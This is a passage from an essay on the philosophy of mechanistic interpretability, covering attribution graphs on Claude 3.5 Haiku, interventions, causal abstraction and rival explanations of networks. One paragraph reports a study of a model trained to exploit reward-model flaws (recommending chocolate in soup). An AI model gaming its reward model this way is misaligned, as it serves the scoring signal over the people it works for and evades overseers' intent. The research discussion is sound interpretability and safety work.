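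### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that does not need a simple model to start from. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how it works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The method has five steps:

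1. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's MLP layers do. For Haiku it has up to 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active at each token on average. Many respond to a recognizable concept.
2. For one particular prompt, they replace the MLP layers with these features. They add a correction wherever the copy differs from the original, and they keep the attention layers looking at the same tokens as before.
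3. They draw an attribution graph, in which arrows run from each active feature to the later features and outputs that it affects. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second.
4. They remove whatever contributes little to the output, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model, to check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

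Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorized the answer, or it might first have identified the state as Texas. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed those for Texas. Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the intermediate step.

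The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues note that the two paths form a coherent feedforward loop, the pattern that Levy and Bechtel discussed in gene networks. However, the same pattern can work differently in different systems. In the cell, gene Z needs both X and Y, whereas in Haiku each path separately makes "Austin" more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku but not how common those mechanisms are.

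### Interventions on features

Researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than on a brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and activation. They can also run the same input twice and change a single number the second time, whereas a neuroscientist cannot return a rat's brain to exactly the same state. Anthropic (2025) released software that lets outside researchers make attribution graphs for models whose weights are public.

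However, it is harder to tell whether an intervention on a network resembles anything the network does normally. To suppress a feature in the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, but these features are never negative in normal use. This suppression does not clearly meet Craver and colleagues' requirement that the activity in an experiment overlap with its normal range. Activating the California features is less of a problem, because they also activate in Haiku without intervention when the prompt mentions Oakland.

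Some of the tests also cannot fail. The experimenters hold the layers before a chosen point at their altered values, so any effects they measure there are bound to match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but it makes a positive result less surprising.

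### How specific a feature should be

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature responded to only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the researchers made the second network larger. Citing one of these features to explain why Haiku wrote "during" is too specific, just as citing "scarlet" is too specific to explain Sophie's pecking, because it leaves out other cases with the same effect.

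A related fault is that a specific feature can take over part of a general one. This might leave a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An explanation that cited this feature would omit those two cities, even though the model might treat them like the rest.

Researchers can find these faults more easily in a network than in a brain, because they can try as many prompts as they like. But they have less to guide their choice of variables. In the pigeon example, we started with a list of shades and grouped those that had the same effect. Here, the list of features depends on the size of the second network, which the researchers chose.

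One remedy is to group features by hand. One of Haiku's Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for naming the state capital. Putting it in a group called "Texas" removes the irrelevant detail. But in a prompt about Texan courts, that detail might be what matters. As with the weight of Hitchcock's picture, the right amount of detail depends on which effects we want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues accept that researchers may want different levels at different times, and suggest that future methods should let general and specific features coexist.

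### Whether a mechanism recurs

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so it does not show how stable its relations are. In one experiment, Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Yet they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not always plan, or the second network may lack the relevant features.

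On a small task, researchers can check every input, which would be impossible with a brain. Ameisen and colleagues checked Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features indicate roughly how large the answer is, while others combine the 6 and the 9 to indicate that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. These results do not fit the carrying method taught in schools.

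Researchers cannot measure stability as thoroughly for ordinary language, because nobody can list every sentence a language model might receive. Lindsey and colleagues also found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. If one mechanism can compensate for another, as backup genes do, an experimenter has to discover both before testing either.

### Detail that is irrelevant and detail that is unexplained

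The experiment with Dallas and Sacramento shows that the group of Texas features makes a difference to the answer, but not that the details of the group make no further difference. To test for conditional irrelevance, an experimenter would have to vary the features within the group while keeping the group's state fixed, and check whether the answer stayed the same.

Researchers can vary a network's features much more precisely than a neuroscientist can vary a brain's cells. The difficulty is deciding what counts as keeping a group of features fixed. Temperature has an exact definition, so we know which changes leave it the same. A group assembled by hand and labelled "Texas" has no such definition. A learned direction is better defined, because its value is an exact function of the units' activations.

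Attribution graphs also leave out parts of the computation because nobody can explain them. The second network for Haiku reproduced the MLP layers with an average error of about 22 per cent. The corrections for these errors affect the output, but researchers cannot interpret them. In one case, Haiku refused a disguised request to write malware. Almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error correction, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

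Other omissions are easier to justify. When Haiku adds two numbers, many active features indicate only that the prompt is about arithmetic. They help explain why it answers with a number rather than a word, but not why it answers 95 rather than 94. Craver and Kaplan's contrasts therefore give a reason to leave these features out when explaining the specific answer.

Adding the corrections makes the copy's output match the original's exactly on the given prompt, but causal abstraction also requires the two to match under interventions. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

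### Where to stop

In neuroscience, there is always a lower level to investigate, and its workings may be unknown. In an artificial neural network, the lowest relevant level is known. It is the arithmetic that the program performs on weights and activations. Simon and colleagues therefore see networks as hard to understand because they are complex, not because any details are hidden.

Knowing how a neural network works at the lowest level does not make that level the best one for explaining its behaviour. Millière and Buckner accept that somebody could write out a language model as one gigantic mathematical function, but they think this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation. They also warn against the "Re-description Fallacy" of settling a debate about what a model can do by saying that it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. They seem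 right, since a model that plans its rhymes and one that improvises them both multiply matrices, and that shared fact cannot explain how they differ.

Explaining a network at a higher level requires deciding how much to leave out. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues removed all but the important parts of the graph and measured how much of the input to those parts they could still account for.

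| Items left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Each extra item adds less than the ones before, but the scores do not reveal a point beyond which further detail makes no difference.

The method sometimes stops tracing causes too early. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the attention layers attended to that word. They probably did so because it followed "Aunt". We therefore cannot use the graph to predict what Haiku would have written if the text had broken off after "Uncle". The researchers fixed the attention patterns to make the calculation manageable, not because the reasons for them were irrelevant.

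Other questions may call for a much coarser answer. For example, the features behind one answer about Texas may do little to explain why larger networks tend to make fewer errors. Simon and colleagues want a theory of how training shapes networks in general, which would describe averages rather than individual features. They compare this project to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

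### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Philosophers who write about these methods mostly agree that the older accounts of mechanism apply to networks. Millière and Buckner combine Machamer and colleagues' account with Woodward's, using interventions to find out what each part of a mechanism contributes. They expect to find mechanisms at several levels, as in neuroscience. According to Williams and colleagues, Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that interpretability research is looking for mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. On this view, no single technique will reveal the mechanism, so researchers have to coordinate many kinds of experiment and revise their theories in light of the results, as other scientists do.

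Williams and colleagues object to the common assumption that each network has one true set of parts. Researchers often treat it as a failure when the same method finds more specific features in one run than in another, but it may not be a failure if several levels of description can be correct. In that case, researchers should choose the features that best support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose.

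This is convincing as a claim about how much detail to include, but it does not imply that every way of dividing up a network is acceptable. A network that stores b + c in a certain place does not store a + b there, whatever the researcher's purpose.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi put more emphasis on what is in the network. They argued in 2025 that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations of what is really inside the model, not merely explanations an audience finds helpful. The two views need not conflict, since a network could contain several such explanations at different levels. But Williams and colleagues would still let the researcher's purpose decide which to use.

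### Labels and usefulness

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) doubt that attribution graphs reveal the model's own concepts. They argue that researchers supply the categories, labels and groups that make the graphs readable, and may then mistake these for discoveries about the model. They also report that the method yields interpretable graphs for about 35 per cent of prompts, higher than the quarter that Anthropic reported for Haiku.

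Anthropic's work on addition provides some support for this criticism. Using only examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature as meaning that a sum ends in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could check every sum. They could not have checked a feature for refusing harmful requests in the same way, and they expect labels for such features to be less reliable.

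But Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, and calling a group of features "California" could not by itself have made Haiku answer "Sacramento". The criticism is therefore strongest when a label is based only on the texts that activate a feature, and weaker when the label has led to a surprising prediction that came true.

Pafla and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them. They imagine a clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients need 2 points to be seen that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, so a raised troponin result would bring the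 total to 2.5 and change the decision. A chatbot could give fluent reasons for the same decision, but staff would have no reliable way to work out what would change it.

This is close to Woodward's requirement that an explanation should answer what-if questions, except that the people using the system must be able to find the answers themselves. That makes sense for a clinic, but as a general standard it has the same drawback as Campbell's preference for variables that people can manipulate, since the quality of an explanation would depend on who was using it. An attribution graph might be useless to a nurse and still correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

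An explanation can also be useful for one task but not for another. Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the language model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features related to the reward model's flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", so an explanation that cited these features would be useful for controlling the language model. But according to the graph, they contributed only weakly to the original answer, and features for recipes in general contributed more. An explanation of the answer's main cause would need to include the recipe features as well.

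Looking for hidden dangers is harder than controlling a known behaviour, because researchers may not know what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their present methods revealed nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because the methods could easily have missed the relevant mechanism.

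## When different explanations pass the same test

Passing an interchange intervention test is good evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would fail. Whether a wrong explanation would fail depends on how freely researchers can choose the alignment map between the network and the simpler model. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation.

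### The triviality argument

One answer is that a system carries out a computation if we can match its physical states to the steps of the computation. Putnam suggested something like this in 1967, but in 1988 he argued that it makes almost everything a computer. His argument needs three premises:

1. A system carries out a computation if some mapping turns the sequence of its physical states into the sequence of the computation's states.
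2. Any group of physical states can count as one computational state, even if they have nothing else in common.
3. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice.

Suppose a rock lying in the sun passes through the states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we count r₁ and r₃ as A, and r₂ and r₄ as B, the rock has run the program. We can do the same for any other program, as long as the rock passes through enough states. In 1992, John Searle similarly argued that the molecules in his wall must be running a word processor.

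David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A program also determines what would have happened if it had started in another state or received another input. Chalmers also required each component of the computation's state to correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts to have the same causal relations as the components.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this reply more precise. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after we redescribe the system using new variables. The rock fails because intervening on it would not change its later states as the program requires. They allow new variables because trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. But allowing them brings back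 some of the freedom Putnam exploited, unless something limits how strange the new variables can be.

### How a map can make the wrong algorithm fit

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and one of its layers has three units that hold a, b and b + c. The output is the first unit plus the third, and nothing later in the network uses the second. This network adds b and c first, but we can still choose variables that make it seem to add a and b first.

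We describe the layer by s = a + b and the second and third units. To change s, we set the first unit to the new s minus b and leave the other two units alone. We can then replace the value of s for the input (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 5, 7).

| | First unit | Second unit (unused) | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | 4 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
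| Base after the swap | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

A model that first adds a and b predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the swap succeeds. It also succeeds for every other pair of inputs, because (s − b) + (b + c) = s + c. The map uses the spare copy of b to calculate the value the first unit must hold for the output to be correct.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result. If a network solves a task, under certain conditions any algorithm that solves the same task passes every interchange test under some alignment map. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart and must have, for each possible output, at least one state that leads to it. The network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit, with a spare unit in each layer. The inputs must also be listable one by one, as sentences are.

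The map that Sutter and colleagues construct works much like a look-up table, with the spare units identifying the input. When a swap creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, the map assigns it a state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, since the map has to contain complete information about the network. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that it can be found.

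### Networks that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer could find such maps, using short stories in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the language model should output Juana's name as the recipient. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tested models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, before and after training.

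Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet when the alignment map was a neural network with several layers, the swaps gave the predicted name every time in randomly initialised models of all sizes. The map, not the random network, had learned from a million swaps to identify who gave what to whom, and to find states that the network turns into the right name. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

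In a second task, a small network had to classify whether two pairs of items both matched or both differed. Complex maps achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on random networks. On trained networks, linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of units, did much worse at the third layer than at the first, so the network seemed to combine its two comparisons at the third layer. This difference between layers disappeared with the complex maps, so a researcher's conclusion about where the network combined the comparisons would have depended on the kind of map.

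Researchers cannot rely on misleading maps being hard to find. Geiger and colleagues emphasize how hard it was to find these maps, and that is true for one algorithm, which copies the first item and works out everything else at the end. A map for that algorithm could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but accuracy on new examples stayed near 50 per cent. For the stories about giving, however, the computer did find the maps.

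### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of possible explanations. The first has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The researchers trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is on. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on or only the second is on.

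They tested two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. For every sub-network, they removed everything outside it and kept the sub-network if it still gave all the right answers. They then tried to assign each unit in these circuits a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. In the second strategy, they started with an algorithm and tried to match its variables to groups of units, keeping the matches that passed every interchange test.

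With the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. For the second, they listed 56 algorithms but tested only two by hand. Both passed, with 159 perfect matches between them, even without counting matches that merely narrowed a broader one.

The numbers are large partly because a unit's activation values can often be divided into "true" and "false" in several ways. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and "and" if we count only 2. The rest of the circuit may rule out some readings, but it often leaves several.

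Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. These counts are underestimates, because the search in this experiment skipped circuits that included most of the network.

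Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding operations beyond four made no noticeable further difference. This suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had at least 3,209 perfect circuits, all in its last few layers.

Some of this variety is less worrying than the rest. A sub-network that works alone is not necessarily the one the whole network uses, just as a backup gene can produce a trait without normally doing so. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore be backups or include unnecessary parts. Two matches for the same algorithm may also both be right if the network passes a value from one layer to the next. The matches for different algorithms are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that intervened on the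 intact network.

### The comparison with strange variables

Franklin-Hall's objection to interventionism has the same form as these results. Her catch-all variable fits a pigeon's pecking perfectly because its definition includes every possible cause. An unrestricted alignment map fits a network perfectly because the map includes whatever calculation the network lacks. In both cases, the causal model looks simple only because its variables hide the complexity.

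The comparison does not hold in two respects. Her catch-all is a true but unhelpful account of when the pigeon pecks, and it stays true when someone shows the pigeon a new target. The map for a random network was fitted to particular examples and may fail on others. New inputs can therefore show that some maps are bad, but they cannot show what is wrong with the catch-all.

However, Woodward's main reply to Franklin-Hall does not work here. He can reject the catch-all because it merges causes that can vary independently, but the new variables in these maps can be set independently of one another. As Geiger and colleagues point out, these variables give perfect control over everything the algorithm describes, so an interventionist who cares only about control has no reason to reject them.

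### Limiting the maps to linear ones

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This makes sense because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can use a linear variable directly. In an earlier experiment with the matching-pairs task, Geiger and others could not align the algorithm with the network's own units, but they could after rotating the variables, which is a simple linear change. In the stories about giving, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly when the model learned the task.

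However, some networks store information in ways that no linear map can separate. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activations, and its place in the sequence in the size of the pattern. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who allow only linear maps are unlikely to find one. Researchers who allow unrestricted maps can find structure that isn't in the network, which is the other side of the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

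Linear maps can also mislead, since the map that made the network seem to add a and b first is linear. Restricting the maps to rotations would exclude it, because a rotation would spread the change over the first two units, making them 4 and 5 and the output 9 instead of 12. But restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation. The smallest networks had many interpretations even when each variable in a circuit had to correspond to a single unit, with no rotation.

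### Requiring success on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that contained names from the training sentences. When they used entirely new names, the complex map no longer worked on the random network. On the trained network, it still worked perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. This is probably the best evidence that the two kinds of success are different.

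Geiger and colleagues think that researchers usually want to explain a general ability rather than a fixed list of answers. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict how the model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, it should not matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

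This remedy works against maps that memorize, but not against every misleading map. The misleading map for the adding network succeeds on all numbers because it follows from a formula. The "exclusive or" network has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there are hardly any new ones to try. The kind of new input also matters, since the random network passed with new sentences but failed with new names.

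### Preferring simpler maps

Another option is to penalize complex maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues studied, an eight-layer map worked before training and throughout it, while maps with one or two layers worked only later in training. If a simple map works on a trained network but not on a random one, training has probably made the variable easier to find.

Nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. They proposed checking how much a probe could memorize, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but these methods can lead to different choices of probe. It seems best to report the accuracy for several kinds of map, along with the results for a random network, rather than choose one kind in advance.

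Simplicity can also mean preferring the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that needing one more unit is reason enough to reject a completely different algorithm. Geiger and colleagues offer a better reason to prefer simple algorithms, which is that learning systems that generalize well may tend to find them. That makes simplicity evidence about what training tends to produce, which could be misleading for a particular network.

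### Accepting several explanations

We could also stop looking for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that seem to describe different things but make identical predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough.

Geiger and colleagues accept a version of this view. They discuss a circuit that computes in one step whether two pairs are alike, and also records whether the first pair matches but never uses that record. With suitable variables, this circuit implements an algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time. They accept this result, and suggest that we are reluctant to describe the circuit this way because of our sense of what makes a good explanation. Their position is consistent, but it makes "the network implements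 this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most readers would assume.

Pluralism is most convincing when the explanations answer different questions or include different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level of detail the same, so their rival explanations do not coexist as easily as a molecular and a cellular account of memory. Rivals that agree about every swap can also differ in how useful they are for other purposes. For example, deleting the unused unit would make the adding network smaller without affecting any answers. The explanation that the network adds b and c first makes this obvious, whereas it is hard to see from the explanation that the network stores a + b.

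### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

We may be able to tell whether two networks work the same way even if we cannot tell which description of a network is right. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Their test makes variants of each model by changing parts that do not matter to the behaviour. It then asks whether the model's activations are more like those of its own variant than like those of the other model. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each model. If the model's own variant is at least as similar s times in total, the score is

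1 − |s/n − 1|.

If a model always resembles its own variant more, s is 2n and the score is 0. If this happens only half the time, s is n and the score is 1, because the test cannot distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting algorithms. The test also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task like the one about giving. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

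These results are encouraging, particularly for the hand-written networks, where the right answer was known. But the method still has some of the earlier problems. To make variants of a language model, researchers must know which parts lie outside its circuit, and the model may have many perfect circuits. The test also measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's, so it depends on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

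### Looking for tests on which rivals disagree

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for inferring mechanisms, drawn mostly from neuroscience. Under these principles, researchers should treat their choice of units, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and should distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses. They should then find out what each component does and how the components depend on one another, check what stays the same across conditions, and revise their choice of components if necessary. At every step, they should ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement.

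Showing that a component matters is different from showing what it does. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. The brief silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect does not show that the silenced region produces the song. Language models can likewise compensate when an experimenter removes some of their attention components.

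Hu and colleagues recommend finding predictions on which rival explanations differ and testing them. In a 2016 experiment, neuroscientists studied activity in both halves of a mouse's brain before it made a movement. Each half might have maintained the activity alone, the two might have acted as backups for each other, or each might have needed the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two halves were therefore partial backups, and each could restore the other.

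This is good advice, and it is more demanding than counting successful swaps for one favoured algorithm. However, Hu and colleagues report no experiments, and their advice works only if the rival explanations lead to different testable predictions. Researchers can adjust an unrestricted map to fit the result of any swap, so they need to limit the maps before they compare the explanations.

The same is true of looking for what stays constant. When researchers train several dictionaries of features on the same network, the individual features can differ while the broader sets of directions they occupy recur, which is a reason to cite the sets rather than the features. But if the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task will recur in every network that meets the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, so its recurrence is not evidence that the networks use it.
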